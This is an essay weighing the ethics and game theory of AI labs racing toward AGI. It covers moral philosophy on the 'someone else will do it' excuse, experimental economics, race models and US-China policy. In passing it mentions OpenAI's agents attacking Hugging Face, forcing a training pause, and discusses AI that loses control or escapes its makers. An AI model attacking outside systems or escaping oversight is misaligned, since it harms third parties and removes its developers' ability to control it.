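Suppose a founder can show that his lab lowers the total risk. A utilitarian will say he should build it. Williams thought utilitarians would give George the same advice and regard it as obviously right, and he thought they were wrong. He argued that each person is specially responsible for their own actions, rather than for other people's. Utilitarianism ignores this because it holds people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine Williams called negative responsibility.

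Williams's objection concerned George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and his deepest convictions. George's opposition to these weapons may be part of what his life is about. The utilitarian asks him to set it aside because another man's plans have changed the calculation. Williams thought this demand absurd, because everyone's projects, including the zealot's, would then determine what George does.

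This objection hardly applies to Amodei, who does not oppose AI and entered the field because he hoped it would cure diseases. It applies more to Musk, who started xAI while saying he would rather pause, and to any employee who thinks nobody should be doing the work she does.

Williams also accepted that consequences can sometimes outweigh a person's objection to an act. In his other example, a botanist called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier will kill them all. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should accept, though not obviously right. If saving nineteen lives can outweigh Jim's objection to killing, then a large enough cut in the risk of human extinction could presumably outweigh a scientist's objection to building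 AI. But Jim's captives understand the offer and beg him to take it, whereas nobody has asked the people AI puts at risk whether they want a careful company to build it at a lower risk to their lives.

Williams added that if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain "would have been lying, like most who use that phrase". Jim's refusal would give Pedro an opportunity, but it would not make him shoot. Similarly, OpenAI's founders gave Google a reason to hurry, but Google's leaders still decided to hurry.

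Utilitarians can reply that George would be putting his own moral purity above the lives of the people the zealot's weapons kill. Glover, who agreed that only consequences matter, gave a more careful answer. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary of his essay for students, reports his view that an act which truly makes no difference is not wrong. But he saw that "someone else will do it" would also excuse a hired killer. He thought that asking what would happen if everyone did the same does not help, because the question has to be about everyone taking such a job when someone else would take it anyway, and the answer is still that taking it makes no difference.

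Glover looked instead for consequences that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who takes the weapons job makes such work a little more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. Publicly refusing on principle makes it a little less respectable and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, the deceit may spread to the rest of his life. Small effects can also grow into what Glover called spirals, as when each person who sells a currency lowers confidence in it and so prompts others to sell.

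Glover admitted that these effects might be too small to matter for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers. He thought that someone as famous as the philosopher Bertrand Russell could make an enormous difference by refusing. In 2015 Altman ran the best-known startup investor in Silicon Valley and Musk was one of the most admired entrepreneurs in the world, so their influence was much closer to Russell's than to George's. Their decision made building AGI look like a serious and even noble goal to ambitious engineers and investors. A founder who appeals to consequences therefore has more to justify than George does, because he has to count the actions of everyone who followed him.

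The political theorist Hannah Arendt distrusted such calculations for another reason. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), she discussed people who had served the Nazi state and defended themselves by saying they had chosen the lesser evil. She wrote that the weakness of this defence is that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil." She thought totalitarian governments deliberately used small evils to accustom officials and the public to larger ones.

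Arendt also addressed the excuse that someone else would have done it. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, said at his trial that almost anyone could have taken his place. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt wrote the judgement she thought the court should have given him. In it, she argued that there is an abyss between what he did and what others might have done, and that he had supported a policy of mass murder by carrying it out.

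Arendt's remark about forgetting is a prediction about how people behave, so it bears on whether a careful company will stay careful. This holds even though building AI is nothing like organising mass murder, and Amodei would deny that he has chosen an evil at all. Someone who enters a race reluctantly may, after some years of success, start to treat winning as the purpose. Amodei has not forgotten the danger, since he still writes long essays about it, but the essays don't show whether his company still acts on that fear when doing so is expensive.

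### When people use the excuse

Glover also worried about people coming to believe that harmful acts are permissible when they make no difference. According to Pomona College, he considered whether that belief should stay secret, since people would use bad versions of it to rationalise terrible behaviour. Economists have since tested how readily people use this excuse. Politicians often use it. Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 both defended British arms exports by saying that someone else would supply the weapons.

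Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir ran a series of experiments on what they call the replacement excuse. In the first version of their paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), they reported that participants were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise do so, but only where no social norm marked the act as immoral. In the published version (2023), they concluded more cautiously that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the effect of the excuse.

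Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found that a norm may not be enough to prevent harmful trades. They set up markets of five buyers and five sellers, in which every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one version, each person could trade only once per round, so anyone who refused saved a donation. In another, any trader could supply or buy everything in the market, so the others could make every trade she refused. The least valuable trades earned the buyer and seller only 20 cents between them. When people could trade only once per round, 16% tried to make these trades, compared with 83% when others could replace them completely.

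On average, the traders still rated trading as about equally inappropriate in every kind of market, but those who could be replaced did it anyway. This conflicts with Bartling and Özdemir's first conclusion, possibly because the experimenters set up the choice differently. In a survey experiment about purchases that cause carbon emissions, Holzmann (2026) likewise found that replacement excuses significantly increased selfish choices. The excuses also led people to think that selfish behaviour was more common and more acceptable.

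These experiments all involved small sums and no company leaders, so we cannot infer from them how much the excuse influences Altman or Amodei. One does help separate "someone else will" from "someone worse will". Ziegler and colleagues grouped people with similar moral preferences and told them so. These traders knew that whoever replaced them would be about as moral as they were, but they traded just as much.

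The researchers also changed how much competition participants expected. Before one of the later trades, they told some participants that an average of 8.5 traders had been active at that point in an earlier session, and told others that nobody had been. Those who expected more competition were more willing to trade. For the same reason, a founder who persuades the industry that a worse company is about to build AGI may bring more companies into the race, including some worse than his own.

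## "No company can slow down alone"

A company may have no good way to leave the race, even if it should never have joined. Executives make a similar point with the futility claim, that slowing down alone is pointless. Anthropic used it in February 2026 to explain a change in its safety policy, and employees of several labs repeated it in their July statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a growing consensus that a lab slowing alone risks "commercial, strategic and technological defeat".

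The claim that no company can slow down alone combines the prediction that slowing down would hurt the company with the prediction that it would do little for anyone else. Either can be true without the other, since a lab that slowed down might ruin itself and still make a catastrophe less likely, or it might lose little and change nothing.

### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. If both slow down, each gets 4 points, and if both race, each gets 2. A lab that slows down alone gets 0, because it loses its customers and the danger remains. The points stand for everything the lab cares about, including its own survival. Whether the labs have any reason to trust each other depends on what a lab gets by racing alone.

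| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This lab races | 5 or 3 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. The lab should race whatever its rival does, because racing gets it 5 rather than 4 if the rival slows down, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races.

If racing alone is worth only 3, the lab does best by copying its rival. It gets 4 instead of 3 by slowing down when the rival slows down, and 2 instead of 0 by racing when the rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

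The lab's choice then depends on the probability, *p*, that it assigns to its rival slowing down. Slowing down gives the lab 4 if the rival also slows down and 0 if it races, which averages 4*p*. Racing gives the lab 3 if the rival slows down and 2 if it races, which averages 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing averages 2 + 3*p*, which is greater than 4*p* for any *p*.

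A company that races alone might win the whole market, but it might also cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone, itself included. Racing alone is worth less as that danger grows. A philosophy teacher works this out in the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Let *W* be the gain from winning, *D* the loss from a catastrophe and *q* the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If nobody builds the AI, everyone gets zero. A side that builds it alone can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is below zero when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*).

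If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is a 10% chance of catastrophe. The post notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival, so fear of losing cannot turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. That fear does mean that, before slowing down, each side needs to be surer that the other will too.

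A commenter replied that a leader might value winning much more highly, because superintelligence could save him from ageing and death. The threshold is 50% for someone who thinks winning would be as good as a catastrophe would be bad. So two executives who agree about the danger can be playing different games because they want different things, and the game an executive blames depends partly on his own preferences.

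### What each game asks of a company

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab may gain nothing by stopping, but it can try to change the payoffs. Suppose a government fines each lab 3 points for racing. Racing alone now yields 2 points instead of 5, and racing together yields −1 instead of 2. Both labs therefore slow down and get 4 points each without being fined. A lab that is really in this position should want the law. The payoffs may explain why it races under the present rules, but they don't give it a reason to oppose new ones.

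Amodei has asked for such rules. The principles he wants in law include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The table doesn't settle whether a lab is justified in racing in the meantime, because "better" there means only better for the lab. A firm that endangers strangers can't justify it by showing that it profits.

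In the assurance game, what leaders say about each other can change what the labs do. Suppose each lab thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will slow down. Slowing down is then worth 3.2 points and racing 2.8, so both slow down. Then one chief executive announces that no lab will ever stop. If this lowers the other lab's estimate to 50%, slowing down is worth 2 points to it and racing 2.5, so it races, as the announcement predicted.

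A promise to slow down if the other lab does would have the opposite effect, and in an assurance game the lab would want to keep it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the promise is unreliable without enforcement, because each lab gains by breaking it. When Amodei said at Davos that he and Hassabis could settle the competition between them, he was describing something closer to an assurance game.

*Against racing to AGI* makes a related point about nations. The paper starts with a prisoner's dilemma that it attributes to supporters of racing, in which each side gets 2 points if both race. It then lowers that score to 1 to account for the added danger. This change alone doesn't affect either side's choice, because a side whose rival races still gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back. The paper's more important argument is that the rival's choice isn't fixed, because a country that races makes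 its rivals more likely to race.

### What the formal models find

Economists and philosophers have built more detailed versions of these games. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), an early example from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its skill minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's level of precaution is the probability that its AI works safely.

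The teams also have a level of "enmity", which runs from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where they think another team's success would be as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. When nobody knows how skilled any team is, each team's level of precautions equals the maximum skill divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams. If that is more than 1, each team takes complete precautions.

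With a maximum skill of 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a precaution level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, both take complete precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero. The pressure to cut corners therefore depends partly on how much each team would hate to see another succeed. A leader who tells his staff and investors that his rivals are reckless or tyrannical may increase that enmity, even if he is right about them.

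*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, the industry moves resources from safety to speed as more firms join. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it competed, so it may as well compete and hope to win. This reasoning makes sense for the firm, but it leaves out the danger the firm adds for everyone else.

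In the same model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. One would not expect this result from the futility claim. A speech would not be enough to make the commitment credible.

Rivals may not always respond that way. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that when one of three similar labs slows down slightly, the other two slow down only if the winner's prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have anyway. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

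Gan's figures are also relevant to the founders who said they were entering a race that already existed. With two labs, his model gives a 53% chance of catastrophe. Adding a third raises it to 75%, because each lab then has one more rival to beat and worries less about the danger it adds.

### Whether danger makes firms slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government making them. In their model, each firm can choose any speed from a complete stop to a full race and change it at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the better firm's AI is ahead of what that research has made safe, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

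If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. In a middle range, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing, much as in the assurance game. If the risk is high enough, an all-out race is no longer stable. A leading firm would then gain by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never did, because a safe period would be worth more to it than the ground it lost. At that level of risk, the futility claim is wrong even for a firm that cares only about its own profits.

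Faster safety research and more patient owners also make pacing easier to sustain. Labs have some influence over both, although the model treats them as fixed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms race even though they expect it to leave them worse off, and finds that this region grows as the risk of catastrophe rises. The two models disagree largely because they value second place differently. Fudenberg and Koh's follower keeps earning money until a disaster happens, so both firms have something to protect. In *Strategic Preemption*, the winner takes nearly everything, so a firm that expects to lose the race has little reason to be careful.

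At present, second place is worth a great deal, as the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI show. This could change if superintelligence let its owner dominate everyone else, but *Against racing to AGI* argues that a small lead probably would not be enough. A developer might be able to dominate its rivals from fifteen steps ahead but not from one. Followers can also catch up by training on the leader's outputs or stealing its model.

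### What one lab would lose and achieve

Gan estimates what happens when one lab slows down alone. In his analysis, three labs start by spending half of their computing power on research into more capable models, and take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He puts the chance of a catastrophe during that period at 75%, a figure he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats as the top of a range. If all three labs followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint value, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 6%.

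The table shows what happens when one lab slows down and the other two respond. The last column comes from Gan's formula for the commercial prize, in which each month of lead improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%.

| Share of computing power the slowing lab spends on research | Its rivals' share | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three slow as much | Its chance of winning the prize |
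|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no slowdown) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

A lab that almost stops its research gives up nearly all chance of winning and achieves only 27% of what a common rule would. So the executives are right that acting together is far better. But if one company could cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 57%, its decision to slow down would not be futile.

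A company can also slow down only partly. A lab that cuts its research from 50% of its computing power to 25% arrives only about four months later, because its stock of chips keeps growing. If its rivals don't slow down, its chance of winning falls from 33% to about 27%. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows down until its rival catches up, finds that the rival won't slow down, and starts racing again. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less value than if it had raced throughout.

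These numbers come from assumptions, not measurements of any real company. Gan chose how much a lead matters so that his labs would race at the speed he had assumed. He also assumed that each lab creates an equal share of the danger. If a careful lab's models are safer than its rivals', its slowdown removes less of the total risk. Anthropic would therefore achieve less by slowing down alone if it is the most careful company, as it claims to be.

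Executives would probably object most to the assumption that a lab's computing power keeps growing whatever the lab does. Investors pay for the next data centre because they expect the lab to have one of the best models. If it falls behind, some of them will back a competitor, customers will switch, and researchers will leave for a lab where they can work on the newest systems. Having less money and fewer people could stretch a four-month delay to a year. Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon the money it has promised to spend with them. The companies that remained at the frontier would be those least willing to slow down, and they would set the pace for everyone.

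Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told CNN in June 2026 that he was in a car with a gas pedal and no brake, as Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic did not call for an immediate pause by a single lab. Despite Clark's comparison, the company can slow its own development, but it has no way to make its competitors slow down too.

Past delays have had mixed results. Google released its chatbot late and was back among the leaders by January 2026, but it had large advertising profits to fund its work while it caught up. Anthropic and OpenAI don't have that income. Meta has more money than they do and still fell behind, so wealth doesn't guarantee a recovery.

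OpenAI has also paused model training on its own. Altman said its agents' attack on Hugging Face forced the pause, according to Axios. The company still released GPT-6 Astra that September and reportedly raised more money from investors two months later. Customers and investors may forgive an emergency pause more readily than a policy of going slower. But the episode shows that a lab can pause without its rivals' agreement, and that a short pause need not ruin it.

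A leader also has more room to slow down than a company in third place. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to tell investors about $30 trillion of potential revenue. A lab that cuts its research can use the spare chips to serve more customers, which may bring in money while its present model is still competitive. Gan mentions this shift, but his model leaves out both that revenue and the customers a lab would lose if it fell behind. Nobody has published a good estimate of whether the gain or the loss would matter more.

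### Whether rivals can see each other

A lab will find it hard to trust a rival's promise to slow down if it can't see what the rival is doing. The public can test a model once its maker releases it, but the maker may have been using a stronger one internally for months. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay in seeing rivals' progress to their model. The longer the delay, the further a cheating firm can get before its rival notices and responds. In their middle range of risk, pacing may therefore work if firms can see each other's progress quickly, and fail if they can't. When the risk is low, no amount of openness will sustain pacing.

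In July, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had studied a harsher case in *Racing to Ruin*, in which a firm that stops can never start again. They report that poor monitoring can make a race to certain disaster self-enforcing, because each firm learns too late that the other has stopped. Very low trust leads to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to the end. Good monitoring brings a smaller problem, because each firm would like to stop only after the other has.

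Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous. In their example with two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn how skilled they are. The teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other, so the information only helps them judge how much safety they must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch a rival and react, which gives each a reason to keep an agreement. Real labs can react too, so models like Fudenberg and Koh's are a better guide to whether labs could keep one.

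Even in the earlier model, a team that knows it is well ahead can be careful and still win. When every team's skill is public, the leader's level of precaution equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a leader that is far enough ahead takes complete precautions. A company that says it is far ahead therefore has a weaker excuse for cutting corners than one that is nearly level with a rival.

Labs can reduce secrecy without waiting for an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms may benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company. Competition law may limit what rivals can agree about their pace, but each lab can let an evaluator report on its own models. A chief executive who says he can't slow down because he can't see what his rivals are building should be willing to show them his own lab's progress.

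## "China will not stop"

Even if every American lab slowed down and let inspectors in, Chinese labs could carry on. American officials relied on this claim when the heads of several labs asked for a slower pace in September 2026. Curi and Caputo's *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration "flatly rejected" those calls and cited a fierce race with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reported that he had warned at an event on 8 September that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI.

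Two weeks later Bessent told CNBC that the labs "can slow down any time they want to". According to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026), he was refusing to shield them from liability, and he blamed OpenAI's management for its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His remark is consistent with his earlier statement only if a lab can slow down without the country losing its lead. If so, that lab can't cite China as the reason for its pace.

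### The case for staying ahead

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the line. Andreessen also dismissed the fear that AI would decide to kill people as a category error, so he saw little danger in hurrying. Anyone who takes that fear seriously but still argues for racing has to show that falling behind China would be worse than the risks of haste.

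Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024, and credited the idea to a draft from the think tank RAND. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, keep key chips from its adversaries, and use the resulting lead to become militarily superior. It would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued four months earlier that a healthy lead would also make AI safer. The United States could "cash in" part of that lead by pausing development to work on alignment at the most dangerous stage, and could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

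The strongest form of the claim combines these arguments. The Chinese government, which already censors and watches its citizens, might use very powerful AI to make its rule permanent and to coerce other countries. If the United States held back, people could still lose control of AI, because Chinese developers would face the same unsolved alignment problems. American restraint might then leave the world with both dangers and nobody able to reduce either.

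*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) accepts that the fear of lasting totalitarian rule is reasonable, but argues that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator at home, and that China might attack before the United States gained a decisive advantage. Even without an attack, the winner might lose control of its AI. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call this combination "the Manhattan trap": an AI powerful enough to give one country lasting dominance is also powerful enough to provoke a war or escape its makers.

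Suppose, to use invented numbers, that racing carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe, whoever causes it. Slowing down would cut this to 10% but raise China's chance of finishing first from 10% to 30%. That removes 10 percentage points of one risk and adds 20 of the other, so the United States should race only if a Chinese victory would be more than half as bad as the catastrophe. If the American lead were long enough that slowing down added only 2 points to China's chance, a Chinese victory would have to be more than five times as bad to justify racing. Hardly anyone could believe that if the catastrophe were human extinction. So we need to know what China is trying to build and how close it is, as well as whether it will continue.

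Aschenbrenner's argument has another weakness. A lead makes AI safer only if whoever holds it is willing to give up some of it by going slower. In September 2026 the United States was ahead and the heads of its leading labs were asking to slow down, but the Trump administration refused because it wanted to stay ahead.

### What China is trying to build

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030, but a country can lead in AI without building AGI. The AI+ Initiative, the government's main blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It concentrates on getting industries to use AI, partly to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI only in a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".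 The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like the end point of a race.

Funding figures support the same conclusion. Zhipu AI, one of the best-known Chinese labs, had raised about $2 billion, including its share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Transformer also found no concerted effort by China's government to bring computing power under central control, which a large state programme to build AGI would need.

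The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, however, have all said that they want to build AGI. Companies can pursue it even if government plans leave it out. No US federal plan called for AGI when Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015. China could also have a secret programme that its published plans don't mention.

Low spending is ambiguous too, because American export controls have kept the best chips from Chinese companies since October 2022. A lab that can't buy chips will spend less on data centres even if it badly wants AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer chips and less capital, it would make little sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on computing power. That explains China's strategy, but also suggests it might change if chips became plentiful.

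Some prominent Chinese scientists disagree with the American approach. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. If they guide policy, China may be working towards AGI by a slower route. The evidence shows only that several Chinese companies want AGI, and that their government has not publicly made it a national goal or paid for it on an American scale.

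### How long the lead is

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best models American companies have released. The American labs also have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead may be longer, though outsiders can't see what Chinese labs are holding back either.

Other published figures measure something different. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. That comparison ended in early 2025, and a gap in test scores doesn't show how many months a lab needs to catch up. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. But users can't download the most capable American models, so the figure mostly shows who leads in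 models that companies give away.

A lead of some months is too short for the United States to halt AI development alone for several years and stay ahead, so the claim that China will not stop is a strong argument against such a halt. It is a much weaker argument against delaying a new model by a few weeks for testing, or moving some researchers from capabilities to safety. Someone who also cites China to reject these smaller measures is ignoring the lead that the United States does have.

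*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that if rivals can close the gap within months, a country that permanently gives up safety rules gets only a temporary advantage. Supporters of racing could answer that a few months might be decisive once AI starts to improve itself. But that would also be the most dangerous time to hurry.

China's speed also depends partly on America's. Chinese labs can learn from American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and Amodei wants stronger measures against it. If American labs advanced more slowly, Chinese labs would have less to copy. They would still make their own discoveries, so a long American pause would eventually let them overtake American labs.

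The American government can lengthen the lead by restricting chips, but it has done so inconsistently. It let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that even Washington has not always acted as if it were in a race. In November 2026 it tightened chip restrictions again, just before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

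### How China answered

China's response to the September slowdown calls was hostile. On 14 September its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper efforts to govern AI. Global Times then accused the American executives of using safety to protect their market position. One analyst told the paper that they wanted to turn a short technical lead into lasting barriers against everyone else. The paper quoted David Sacks, a former White House AI official, who had similarly called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning an attempt by companies to get rules that suit them.

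Guo's answer leaves open the possibility that China would slow down. He was asked about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. The essay in which Amodei proposed bringing China into a common slowdown also called for continued chip controls against it. A Chinese official could object to a slowdown paired with chip controls without objecting to every possible agreement.

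Meanwhile, the two governments were starting to talk. Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the talks did not cover chip export controls. By the end of Xi's state visit that week, the governments had agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

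In November Bessent said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he did not commit the United States to slowing down. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that Trump told CBS he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position", and that he said China had no such restrictions. He was wrong about China, which since August 2023 has required security assessments for many chatbots that companies offer to the public, although the assessments concentrate on political content rather than on loss of control.

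At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

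Xi's call for coordination may have been only publicity, and a government can talk about human control without giving up much. But neither government offered, in any of the agreements they announced, to slow down if the other did. The claim that China will not stop is therefore still a prediction. It would be much better supported if the United States had made a serious offer, with inspections on both sides, and China had turned it down.

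### What companies have asked for in China's name

In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. Transformer cites a New Yorker report for this, in which one official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's founders were looking for more money at the time, and the episode shows how early a lab used claims about a rival nation to ask for public funds. China may have had such a project, but the evidence now public doesn't show one.

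Mark Zuckerberg used China to argue against regulation when he appeared before the US Senate in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovations such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese competitors that faced different rules. A news photographer's picture of his notes shows that he was also prepared to argue, if anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies. Zuckerberg was defending a social network in trouble over privacy, and neither argument concerned AGI or a weapon.

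In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Marc Andreessen co-founded, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Musk, who owned a frontier lab, supported the bill, so people inside the race disagreed about whether such tests would let China win. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

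OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions China more than thirty times and invokes it in every policy proposal. The company wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and wider freedom to train models on copyrighted work. It described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". More data centres might well help the United States stay ahead. Granting the copyright request would help too, but it would also save OpenAI from paying authors and publishers. Congress could have kept American labs competitive by letting them train on copyrighted work for a fixed fee.

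The same argument has since entered election campaigns. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry's agenda and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Those policies might include a law that slowed every American lab equally, even though no lab would then have to slow down alone.

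Companies have used the rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China, while Nvidia has said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Joe Biden's officials cited the race when they restricted chip exports, and Donald Trump's officials cited it when they removed Biden's rules on AI safety. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, said it is "an open secret" in Washington that people can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

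Some of the people who make the argument have acted on it at a financial cost. When Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, one of its executives told the Financial Times that the decision would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Giving up that revenue is better evidence of sincerity than asking for subsidies, and it is hard to explain as a sales pitch. But it does not show that Amodei is right about China, and chip controls also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

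### How talk of a race could start one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, makes the best-known case against the race story in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the account of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance over everyone else is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He disputes this specific account, not the existence of competition between the US and China. He fears that people who believe the account and act on it could make it true.

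Scholars of international relations use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one state's attempt to protect itself looks like a threat to another, which then arms as well. Suppose Chinese officials want AI mainly for factories and hospitals. They read that the American president has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that a commission advising Congress recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. They can't tell whether these are real plans or bids for votes and money. To be safe, they start a large AGI programme of their own, and American officials then point to it as proof that China had been racing all along.

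Parts of this cycle have already happened. Two professors who had advised China's government told The New York Times in 2017 that the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over a champion of the board game Go was a kind of Sputnik moment for China. China published its plan to lead the world in AI that July. American defence contractors and officials read the plan as a challenge, and a commission under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, later called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. In the summer of 2025, Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant pointed out that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

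This evidence is suggestive but thin. A single conversation can't show how China's leaders make decisions, and no published document shows that they changed their plans for AGI because of American speeches. Much of the published argument also comes from a few people who work together. Transformer's article, for example, is based largely on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

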